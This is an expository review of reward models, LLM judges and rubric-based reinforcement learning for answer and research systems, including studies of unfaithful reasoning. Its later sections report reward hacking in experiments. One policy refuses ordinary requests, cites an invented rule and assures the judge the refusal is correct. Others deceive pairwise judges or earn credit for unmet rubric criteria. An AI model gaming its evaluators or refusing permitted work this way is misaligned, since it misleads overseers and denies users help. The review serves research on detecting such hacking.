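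In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels all the data by following general instructions. Developers train a reward model on those labels and use the pattern of its scores on the same data to find groups of examples that the language model probably mislabelled. People correct those examples, and the process repeats. The paper reports that this method matches the label quality of full human annotation and removes most of the human work.

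This approach should find erratic mistakes more easily than consistent ones. If the language model occasionally chooses an unsupported answer, the reward model's scores will tend to disagree with that label, which makes the pair stand out. If the language model always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn the same preference and agree with every label. People checking the pairs that stand out would then correct the erratic mistakes but miss much of the bias toward longer answers.

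Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, look for mistakes by testing against human labels instead. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and repeated this cycle eight times:

1. People label some pairs under a strict protocol. They may consult language models, and they must use a search engine when a task involves checking facts, but the final judgement is theirs.
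2. Several language models label other pairs. Their prompts include similar pairs with human labels as examples.
3. The researchers fit a reward model to the machine labels and test it on the human ones.
4. Software looks for new pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes, up to eight for each mistake, and sends them to the language models for labelling.

The cycles produced about a million pairs. A later, automated stage extended the method to the remaining public data. It kept existing labels that matched the reward model's predictions, had language models relabel many of the others, and filtered the data further with a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. This left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

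Liu and colleagues varied the filtering in one cycle to see where the gain came from. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points over the starting model, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone, so a human label can also improve machine labels on other pairs.

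But the human contribution depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a machine-written guide to what matters in that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each row used a different set of pairs, and that difference alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. People who worked only from the two answers may therefore have added nothing to the score. A developer who pays for human labels on cited answers should probably spend some of the money on tools for checking sources, even if that means fewer labels.

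These ablations measure the reward model's accuracy on stored answers to general questions, mathematics, safety prompts and similar tasks, not the quality of a policy trained with it. Liu and colleagues caution that better scores on RewardBench, the most widely used of the seven benchmarks, often don't carry over to other tests. Human labels can also be used to adjust a judge rather than to fit a reward model. At RedNote, for example, experts calibrate the judges.

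### Calling a strong judge only when needed

A small reward model and a much larger LLM judge can divide the work in the same way during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted an 8-billion-parameter reward model to about 6,800 human-labelled pairs. For each new pair of answers, the model estimates how much better one answer is than the other and how much the pair differs from the training data. If that difference from the training data is above a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before choosing.

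The method calls a stronger judge when a pair of answers is unfamiliar to the reward model, because the reward model may be making a mistake that a judge with broader training can avoid. A small lead for one answer does not by itself trigger a call, because a stronger judge has little to add when people are evenly split between the two answers.

On RewardBench, this worked considerably better than sending the same number of pairs at random:

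| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Time, by uncertainty | Time, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

Sending 24% of pairs to the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible gain in about half the time. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the fairest comparison holds time constant. At about 540 seconds, choosing pairs by uncertainty reached 90.6%, compared with 89.1% for choosing them at random.

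In the training experiment, the policy wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 questions, which makes six pairs per question. The advantage of an answer is its average lead over the other three. Suppose the reward model gives answer A leads of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, for an advantage of 0.37. If the last pair is unfamiliar and the judge picks A, the method replaces 0.1 with a lead that represents near certainty, such as 4.6 for 99%, and A's advantage rises to 1.87. If the judge picks the other answer, the lead becomes −4.6 and A's advantage falls to −1.2. The judge and its biases can therefore influence training much more than the judge's share of the pairs suggests.

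Xu and colleagues tested the trained policies on three benchmarks of open-ended questions:

| Reward | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5 | 22.3 | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 28.1 | 25.4 | 7.65 |
| 18.3% of pairs to the judge, by uncertainty | 29.8 | 26.5 | 7.71 |
| 17.5% of pairs to the judge, at random | 28.5 | 26.0 | 7.45 |

The reward model alone added 3.6 points on Arena-Hard, and the 21,363 judge calls in the third row added another 1.7. The improvement from the judge calls is consistent across the benchmarks but small, and LLM judges produced all the scores, so some of it could reflect preferences that those judges share with DeepSeek-R1. The published comparison doesn't include a policy trained with the judge on every pair, so it doesn't show how much more could have been gained. None of the questions involved retrieved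 sources.

Sending only unfamiliar pairs to the judge misses the reward model's errors on familiar ones. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers separately from their content, sending 44% of pairs to the judge gave 93.6% accuracy on the easy pairs, almost the same as the 94.0% from using the judge throughout. On the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% when the judge handled every pair. A fixed preference for long or well-formatted answers can make the reward model wrong on pairs that resemble its training data, and those pairs never reach the judge.

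Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could also go to people, whose labels would then cover the kinds of answers the current policy writes. To find mistakes that the reward model makes with high confidence, developers would need people to label a random sample of the pairs it handles alone.

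## Training answer systems with an LLM judge as the reward

WebGPT and GopherCite each needed more than 20,000 human comparisons. Newer answer systems are trained on ratings from language models instead, and they differ in how much discretion they give the judge. In the simplest set-up, the judge picks the better of two answers. In more structured ones, it checks an answer against a list of criteria, looks for particular facts, or tests whether each step of the reasoning follows from the sources.

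### Fitting a reward model to another model's choices

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, replaced human raters with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI:

1. Twelve language models answer web questions from retrieved passages, describe restaurants from structured data and summarise BBC articles. Each pair contains answers from two randomly chosen models.
2. o3-mini compares the answers on hallucination (claims that the source doesn't contain), comprehensiveness and verbosity. On web questions, it also compares attribution, meaning whether the answer refers to its sources. It then picks an overall winner, giving hallucination and comprehensiveness more weight.
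3. The researchers fit an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model to 35,000 of these choices.
4. The policy writes 16 answers to each new prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the researchers fine-tune the policy on the winners.

Human annotators who followed the same procedure agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 pairs, and on 79% of the web questions. The reward model matched o3-mini's choices on 84.3% of new pairs, while the best of ten existing reward models matched 75.9%. That comparison favours the new model, which had learned from o3-mini's choices. Its agreement with people is probably lower than 84.3%. If its departures from o3-mini's labels were unrelated to o3-mini's own disagreements with people, it would match people on

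$$0.843 \times 0.81 + 0.157 \times 0.19 = 71\%$$

of pairs, where the second term covers pairs on which the two differences cancel out.

Three kinds of evaluator compared the answers a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote before and after one round of training. The table shows how often each preferred the new answer.

| Evaluator | All three tasks | Web questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model used in training | 69.2% | 64.2% |
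| o3-mini | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| People | 66.0% | 62.0% |

The reward model produced the training signal and o3-mini produced its labels, so neither is an independent evaluator. The human figures therefore matter most, and they support a real improvement overall. But they come from only 150 pairs, and the result for web questions (31 of 50) could be due to chance.

The close match between people and models was also observed after very light optimisation. Picking the best of 16 answers produces a KL divergence of at most 1.8 by the formula used for WebGPT, compared with about 12 in WebGPT's reinforcement-learning run. The match might not hold after longer training.

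### Rubrics that change during training

DR Tulu's judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marks one criterion at a time with 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights. A fixed rubric can become less useful as the policy changes, so Shao and colleagues revise it throughout training:

1. Before training, software searches the web for each question, and a language model writes criteria from the results. These criteria stay in the rubric.
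2. At each training step, GPT-4.1 receives the policy's eight answers, their search histories and the current rubric. It proposes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones. Some reward useful content that only some answers found, and others penalise faults.
3. Software removes any added criterion on which all eight answers received the same mark. Of the rest, it keeps the five whose marks vary most.

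Suppose four answers about jellyfish receive these marks on three added criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the nerve net | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how the net coordinates swimming | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Copies its sources word for word | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.25** | |

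Answer C, for example, scores (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.5. The software would drop the nerve-net criterion because every answer meets it. The scores would become 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, but the GRPO advantages would stay exactly the same. Dropping the criterion therefore saves judge calls without affecting that step. But if the policy later stopped describing the nerve net, the reward would not penalise the omission until GPT-4.1 proposed the criterion again.

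Keeping the criteria with the most varied marks has another weakness. If a criterion is so vague that the judge marks it almost at random, its marks will vary a lot, and the software will tend to keep it.

Revising the rubric can catch faults that nobody anticipated. In a small test, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. The initial rubric had one criterion, about citing the first paper in the field. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code. The fixed rubric did nothing to discourage this, but the revised rubric penalised the code, and it became less common.

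The judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the sources. An answer could therefore satisfy a criterion such as "discusses relevant benchmarks" by citing a made-up benchmark. A criterion that names the benchmarks is harder to satisfy falsely. A language model with web search classified 22% of the criteria written without searching as stating a specific fact, compared with 56% of those written from search results and 52% of those added during training. A separate citation reward does compare each claim with the cited text.

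### What DR Tulu gained

The final 8-billion-parameter policy improved on all four benchmarks of long answers:

| Benchmark | Evaluating judge | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 | 88.3 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 38.1 | 52.8 | 14.7 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 68.5 | 75.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Gemini 2.5 | 39.0 | 45.4 | 6.4 |

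The average rose from 54.5 to 65.6, about the same as the 64.9 that OpenAI's Deep Research scored at the time. On ScholarQA-CS2, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 65% to 91%.

GPT-4.1-mini was both the training judge and the evaluator on ResearchQA. If the policy had mainly learned to suit that model's scoring, ResearchQA would probably show the largest gain, but the largest gain is on a benchmark judged by Gemini. This is only a rough test, since the benchmarks use different questions and scales, and it cannot detect preferences that Gemini and GPT models share. People wrote or checked the benchmarks' criteria, but language models applied them, so none of the four scores includes a person's rating of an answer.

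Several shorter runs show which parts of the method mattered. Training started from an earlier checkpoint that averaged 54.7. After 500 steps, the average was 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with question-specific criteria written without searching, and 56.7 with criteria written from search results. Almost all of these gains came from ScholarQA-CS2, and scores on the other three benchmarks stayed about the same or fell slightly even with the search-based criteria. Revising the rubric during training added up to two more points.

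The judge didn't have to be stronger than the policy for the policy to improve. Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had built DR Tulu, both to write the criteria and to mark the answers. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average score had risen from 54.5 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT judges. This may have worked because checking one criterion is easier than writing a report, and because the model that wrote the criteria could compare several answers.

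### Deriving the question and the rubric from evidence

DR Tulu starts with a question and works out what a good answer should contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, reverse the order. They collect evidence on a topic, then write a question and a rubric that fit it:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, starts from a topic in Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into narrower questions, then splits those again. It retrieves passages for each one. The resulting "evidence tree" has about 39 end points on average.
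2. The model selects about five end points that belong together and merges them into one research question.
3. It writes about seven criteria for that question. Roughly four require a specific fact and come with the supporting passages. The others require reasoning, such as a comparison.
4. GPT-5.1 checks whether the question, criteria and evidence match. It revised 91.5% of the examples and dropped 7.9%, which left 9,064.

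A tree about jellyfish might produce the criterion "states that jellyfish have a nerve net but no central brain", along with the passage that establishes it. The training judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, receives that passage so it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge, and scores the answer on the criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric makes up 50% of the total reward, citation quality and correct format 20% each, and searching 10%.

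Zhu and colleagues tested whether such criteria help a judge notice false statements. They changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports, such as names, dates and negations. With the evidence-based rubrics, the judge scored the original above the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written from the question and a web-style search. The altered facts were clear errors, so the test is weaker evidence about subtler faults, such as a claim that slightly overstates its source.

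DeepRubric's trained policy, which also has 8 billion parameters, averaged 68.3 on three of DR Tulu's benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 1,900 training steps. DeepRubric used 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and DR Tulu used about 9,700, but better criteria don't explain all of the difference. DeepRubric searched a local collection instead of the live web during training, and the two projects used different GPUs. The number of answers each policy wrote during training is a fairer comparison. DeepRubric's policy wrote 71,680, and DR Tulu's wrote 486,400, or 6.8 times as many.

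DR Tulu also kept improving after step 1,900. Its final version averages 69.8 on these three benchmarks, 1.5 points above DeepRubric. When Zhu and colleagues doubled both their training set and the length of training, their policy reached 69.4. The final scores aren't strictly comparable because the two projects tested on somewhat different sets of questions.

Runs that kept the same questions and changed only the rubrics give better evidence about the criteria themselves. After 75 steps, the averages were:

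| Rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| Written from the question alone | 64.8 |
| Written from the question and search results | 63.3 |

Even without revision, the evidence tree beat the best alternative, though by less than a point. The last two rows also conflict with DR Tulu's finding that criteria written from search results did better than those written without searching. Differences of one or two points between single training runs may therefore not be reliable.

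DeepRubric separates training from evaluation more cleanly than DR Tulu, since its Qwen judge scored none of the benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues also had three people with research experience compare 30 of its reports with DR Tulu's, without knowing which system had written which:

| Quality | DeepRubric better | Tie | DR Tulu better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and support | 15 | 8 | 7 |
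| Citations | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Overall | 12 | 10 | 8 |

All three margins could be due to chance. Both systems were also trained against LLM judges, so comparing them can't establish whether people prefer either system's reports to those it wrote before reinforcement learning.

### Correct answers reached by unfaithful reasoning

Rubrics mostly grade the finished report. A policy can also reach a correct answer while ignoring the documents it retrieved, perhaps because it remembered the answer or guessed. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested for this in Search-R1, whose reward depended only on matching the correct final answer. They measured three kinds of faithfulness on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages:

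| What they checked | Search-R1's score |
|---|---|
| Does each search query follow from the reasoning before it? | 0.817 |
| Does the reasoning after a search make proper use of the retrieved passages? | 0.564 |
| Does the final answer appear in the reasoning before it? | 0.774 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two, and software checked the third by matching text. The policy did worst on the use of evidence, where nearly half of the reasoning steps failed. These checks cover only what the policy wrote. Written reasoning can agree with the passages without reflecting how the policy reached its answer.

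Another version of Search-R1, trained with an added reward for correct format, answered almost the same share of questions correctly (43.6%, compared with 43.3%) but scored only 0.236 on its use of passages. It often started the next search without discussing what it had found in the last one.

### Adding faithfulness to the reward

Zhou and colleagues then trained a policy with their method, VERITAS, which adds a small reward for making proper use of retrieved passages. Calling a large judge at every step would have been too slow, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and used 24,000 of them to train a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its verdicts. In the version that worked best, the reward was

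$$R = \text{correct answer} + 0.05 \times \text{faithful use of passages}$$

They used only the correct-answer reward for the first pass through the data, then phased in the faithfulness reward. Averages over seven question-answering datasets were:

| Training reward | Correct answers | Faithful use of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 0.608 |
| Correct answer and format | 43.6% | 0.363 |
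| Correct answer and faithfulness from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 |
| Correct answer, with faithfulness added later | 44.7% | 0.697 |

The faithfulness reward did not reduce accuracy, and adding it later gave a small gain. Three repeat VERITAS runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy is measured against a reference answer, so it doesn't depend on any judge's preferences.

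The faithfulness column is weaker evidence because its scores come from the same 14-billion-parameter model that supplied the reward. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples to check the model and agreed with it on 91. But those examples came from Search-R1's output, so they don't test whether the model remained accurate when judging output from policies trained to score well with it.

The results for individual datasets don't fit well with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that more faithful reasoning leads to more correct answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose by 4.2 points while faithfulness hardly changed (0.349 to 0.354). On Natural Questions, faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.933, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The extra reward may have improved accuracy in some other way, for example by changing how the policy searched.

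### CRAFT and four checks on the reasoning

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, put more of the reward on the reasoning. Their method, CRAFT, trains only the writing stage, with the documents already retrieved. The policy writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons from them and gives an answer. A judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then makes four yes-or-no checks:

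- The reasoning follows the plan.
- It cites only the listed documents.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.
- The cited documents support the claims.

The faithfulness reward is the share of four equally weighted checks that an output passes. Reasoning that misrepresents its documents can still earn 0.75, because the other three checks test only whether the parts of the output are consistent with each other. Software adds rewards for correct format, listing the right documents and matching the reference answer.

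On MuSiQue, a difficult set of multi-step questions, the results depended strongly on the size of the policy:

| Policy size | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Faithful before | Faithful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.9% | 26.9% | 5.1% | 28.4% |
| 3 billion | 12.0% | 41.4% | 24.3% | 58.7% |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 53.1% | 58.5% | 83.9% |

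On HotpotQA, the largest policy's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 64.1% and its faithfulness from 83.3% to 96.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that training for faithfulness usually brings modest gains in accuracy and does not reduce it. The table does not isolate the effect of the faithfulness reward, since CRAFT also rewarded correct answers and the right choice of documents, and those rewards alone would be expected to raise accuracy.

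The judge used in training also produced the faithfulness figures, but for these it gave one overall verdict per answer instead of averaging four checks. Liu and colleagues checked its reliability against human annotations, but its scores may still favour CRAFT over systems that never trained against it. It rated the 7-billion-parameter policy slightly more faithful on MuSiQue than GPT-5-mini (83.4%) and clearly more faithful than DeepSeek-V3.2 (76.9%). Human raters or a judge from another model family would have to confirm that ranking.

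### Training and evaluating with the same kind of judge

When the same judge is used for training and evaluation, the measured gain includes whatever the policy gained by exploiting that judge's biases. Switching to a different evaluator removes only the errors that the two judges don't share. Kohli found, using a panel of nine judges, that models from different companies share many errors. A Gemini judge is therefore not an independent check on a policy trained with a GPT judge, though it is a better one than another GPT judge.

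The five experiments differ considerably in how well they guard against this problem:

| System | Training judge | Evaluator | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Reward | Reward model fitted to o3-mini's choices | The same reward model, o3-mini and people | 300 pairs to check labels, 150 to compare answers before and after training |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini on one benchmark, other LLMs on three | None in the benchmark scores |
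| DeepRubric | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gemini and GPT models | 30 pairs, three raters each, comparing it with DR Tulu |
| VERITAS | 14-billion-parameter model imitating Claude | The same model for faithfulness, reference answers for accuracy | 100 labels to check the judge |
| CRAFT | Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same model for faithfulness, reference answers for accuracy | Annotations to check the judge |

DR Tulu's development shows why a separate evaluator is useful, because choosing between two of its training runs by reward would have selected the worse policy. One run skipped the initial training on example answers and started directly with reinforcement learning. It achieved a higher training reward than the run that included that stage but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned GPT-4.1-mini's particular preferences, or that the benchmarks measured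 qualities missing from the training rubrics. Within a single run, however, higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores.

Reference answers avoid the problem for short factual questions, but they can't show which of two long reports is better. To find out, people would need to compare reports from before and after training, with the cited sources open. If they truly preferred the new reports 60% of the time, a study would need about 200 pairs, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. One rating per pair would take about 33 hours in total if each took 10 minutes, as WebGPT's comparisons did, whereas DR Tulu's final training run took 70 days.

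## Experiments on policies that learn to exploit their raters

The developers of DR Tulu found signs of reward hacking while building a research agent. Other researchers have tried to produce it deliberately, usually with a version of the design that Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimisation. In this design, one judge supplies the reward, and a gold evaluator periodically scores the policy's answers during training. The gold scores aren't part of the reward, but in some experiments, including Gao and colleagues' own, the gold evaluator also labels the examples used to train the judge.

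Suppose the training judge's average score goes from 0.50 to 0.65 to 0.80 over a run, while the gold evaluator's goes from 0.40 to 0.50 to 0.45. The initial difference of 0.10 could mean that the training judge is more lenient. The second half of the run is evidence of hacking, because a fixed difference in leniency can't make one score rise while the other falls. But if the gold evaluator shares the training judge's mistakes, both scores rise and hacking looks like improvement.

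None of the experiments below involved retrieval, although two supplied documents with each question. In most of the experiments, the gold evaluator was another language model rather than a person.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons at length before scoring makes a better reward. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold evaluator:

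1. GPT-OSS-120B scored answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce these scores. Non-reasoning judges learned only the score. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.
3. Three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained against the judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.
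4. GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The table compares each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on stored answers (Krippendorff's alpha) with what happened to the policies.

| Training judge | Alpha | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 0.897 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 0.860 | Collapsed |
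| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | Rose to high levels |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | Rose to high levels |

Agreement on stored answers did not predict the result. Training with the highest-alpha judge led to a collapse, while the lowest-alpha judge produced high gold scores. By the end, the training judges gave almost every policy close to full marks. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse. Reasoning judges trained on shorter reasoning did worse.

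The reasoning judges were less successful than they seemed. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it consistently refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and added text assuring the judge that the refusal was correct. GPT-OSS-120B gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

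GPT-4.1 was also vulnerable. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, it rated this 8-billion-parameter policy's answers above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put the policy ahead of Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy scored 39%. Policies built from the other two starting models did less well on Arena-Hard. But a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 91% and 86% on the two parts, close to OpenAI's o3. That policy also relied on deceiving the judge.

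Imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning probably taught the small judges some of its weaknesses. A policy that found those weaknesses in a 4-billion-parameter judge could exploit them in the larger model. That would explain why policies learned tricks that GPT-OSS-120B penalised when their judges were trained without that reasoning, though it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 accepted the answers.

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in story-writing experiments, where policies trained with non-reasoning judges usually reached a higher peak gold score. Their gold evaluator gave verdicts without reasoning, whereas GPT-OSS-120B reasons first. In both studies, policies scored best when the training judge and the gold evaluator either both reasoned first or both did not. Gold scores may therefore partly measure how similar the training judge is to the gold evaluator.

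A developer would notice this exploit by reading a few answers, because the policy refused ordinary requests. An answer that looked helpful and cited a real but irrelevant page would be much harder to spot.

### How policies fool a rubric judge

Rubrics make hacking easier to locate because a gold evaluator can check the same criteria one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Their gold evaluator was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, models that agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

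Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three panel models rejected. They call this the exploitation rate. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count towards the rate if even one panel model accepts it.

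| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the panel considered unmet. The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

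A test on existing answers would have understated the gap between these judges. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, a gap of two to four times. During training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, although that count uses a stricter definition of error.

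Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds, with help from GPT-5.4. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might credit an answer for naming a jellyfish's nerve net when the criterion also asks how the net coordinates swimming. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or had left out, and in 29% the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges. Writing criteria that each check a single fact might prevent many mistakes of the first kind.

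The same paper proposes a check that doesn't need a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write answers that fit the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training.

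Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in an LLM judge, also measured how much hacking lowered performance. Ordinary training on medical questions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1. This decline could have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. After training on a different set of tasks, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bonus. This experiment also had no retrieval, and it measured true quality by a language model's score without the bonus.

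### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions with answers from the untrained model. Given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, show what had changed:

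| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers were much longer. LLM judges often favour length, so that bias cannot explain why these judges preferred the untrained model.

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Under 9% depended on avoiding faults or on the judge verifying that a statement was true. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content that should be present, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for faults to avoid. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than anticipating all the ways it could be misleading or padded. The evidence is a correlation, and the researchers did not retrain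 the policy with rebalanced rubrics. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics are meant to fill such gaps during training by adding penalties for faults that appear in the answers.

Rubrics for cited answers can also fail on questions that the sources cannot answer. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 such tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that demands a firmer conclusion than the documents support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. One criterion in a model-written rubric gave full marks for the answer 0.0%. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no probability scored 36.

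The test uses Claude Opus 5 as the attacker instead of training a policy. One model writes a rubric from the question and documents, and Claude Opus 5 tries to write an answer that will score well on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this attack and a prepared honest answer. Claude Opus 5 then checks the attack against a list of claims that the documents do and don't support. The attack succeeds if it breaks the rules on that list and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

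Attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics from 11 models on a common set of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks that the researchers chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%. The rates were zero when the rubrics followed the lists of supported claims. This is partly because the rubric and the final check then use the same standard, but it also suggests that Haiku can apply a good rubric to these questions.

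The exact rates depend on the checker. Qin and colleagues kept one model's 45 rubrics, the attacks and the scores fixed and changed only the final checker. The success rate rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and 67% with another. Opus 5 wrote the rubrics with the lowest rate, 8%, but it was also the attacker and the checker. The results are good evidence that model-written rubrics can reward unsupported claims, but weaker evidence about how often they do.

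### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by leaving out a new random share of the criteria at each step. The same reduced rubric applies to all 16 answers to a question, so their scores stay comparable. The method adds no judge calls.

Its effect can be worked out for a single answer. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between the answer's mark on that criterion and the group's average. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead over the group has

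$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

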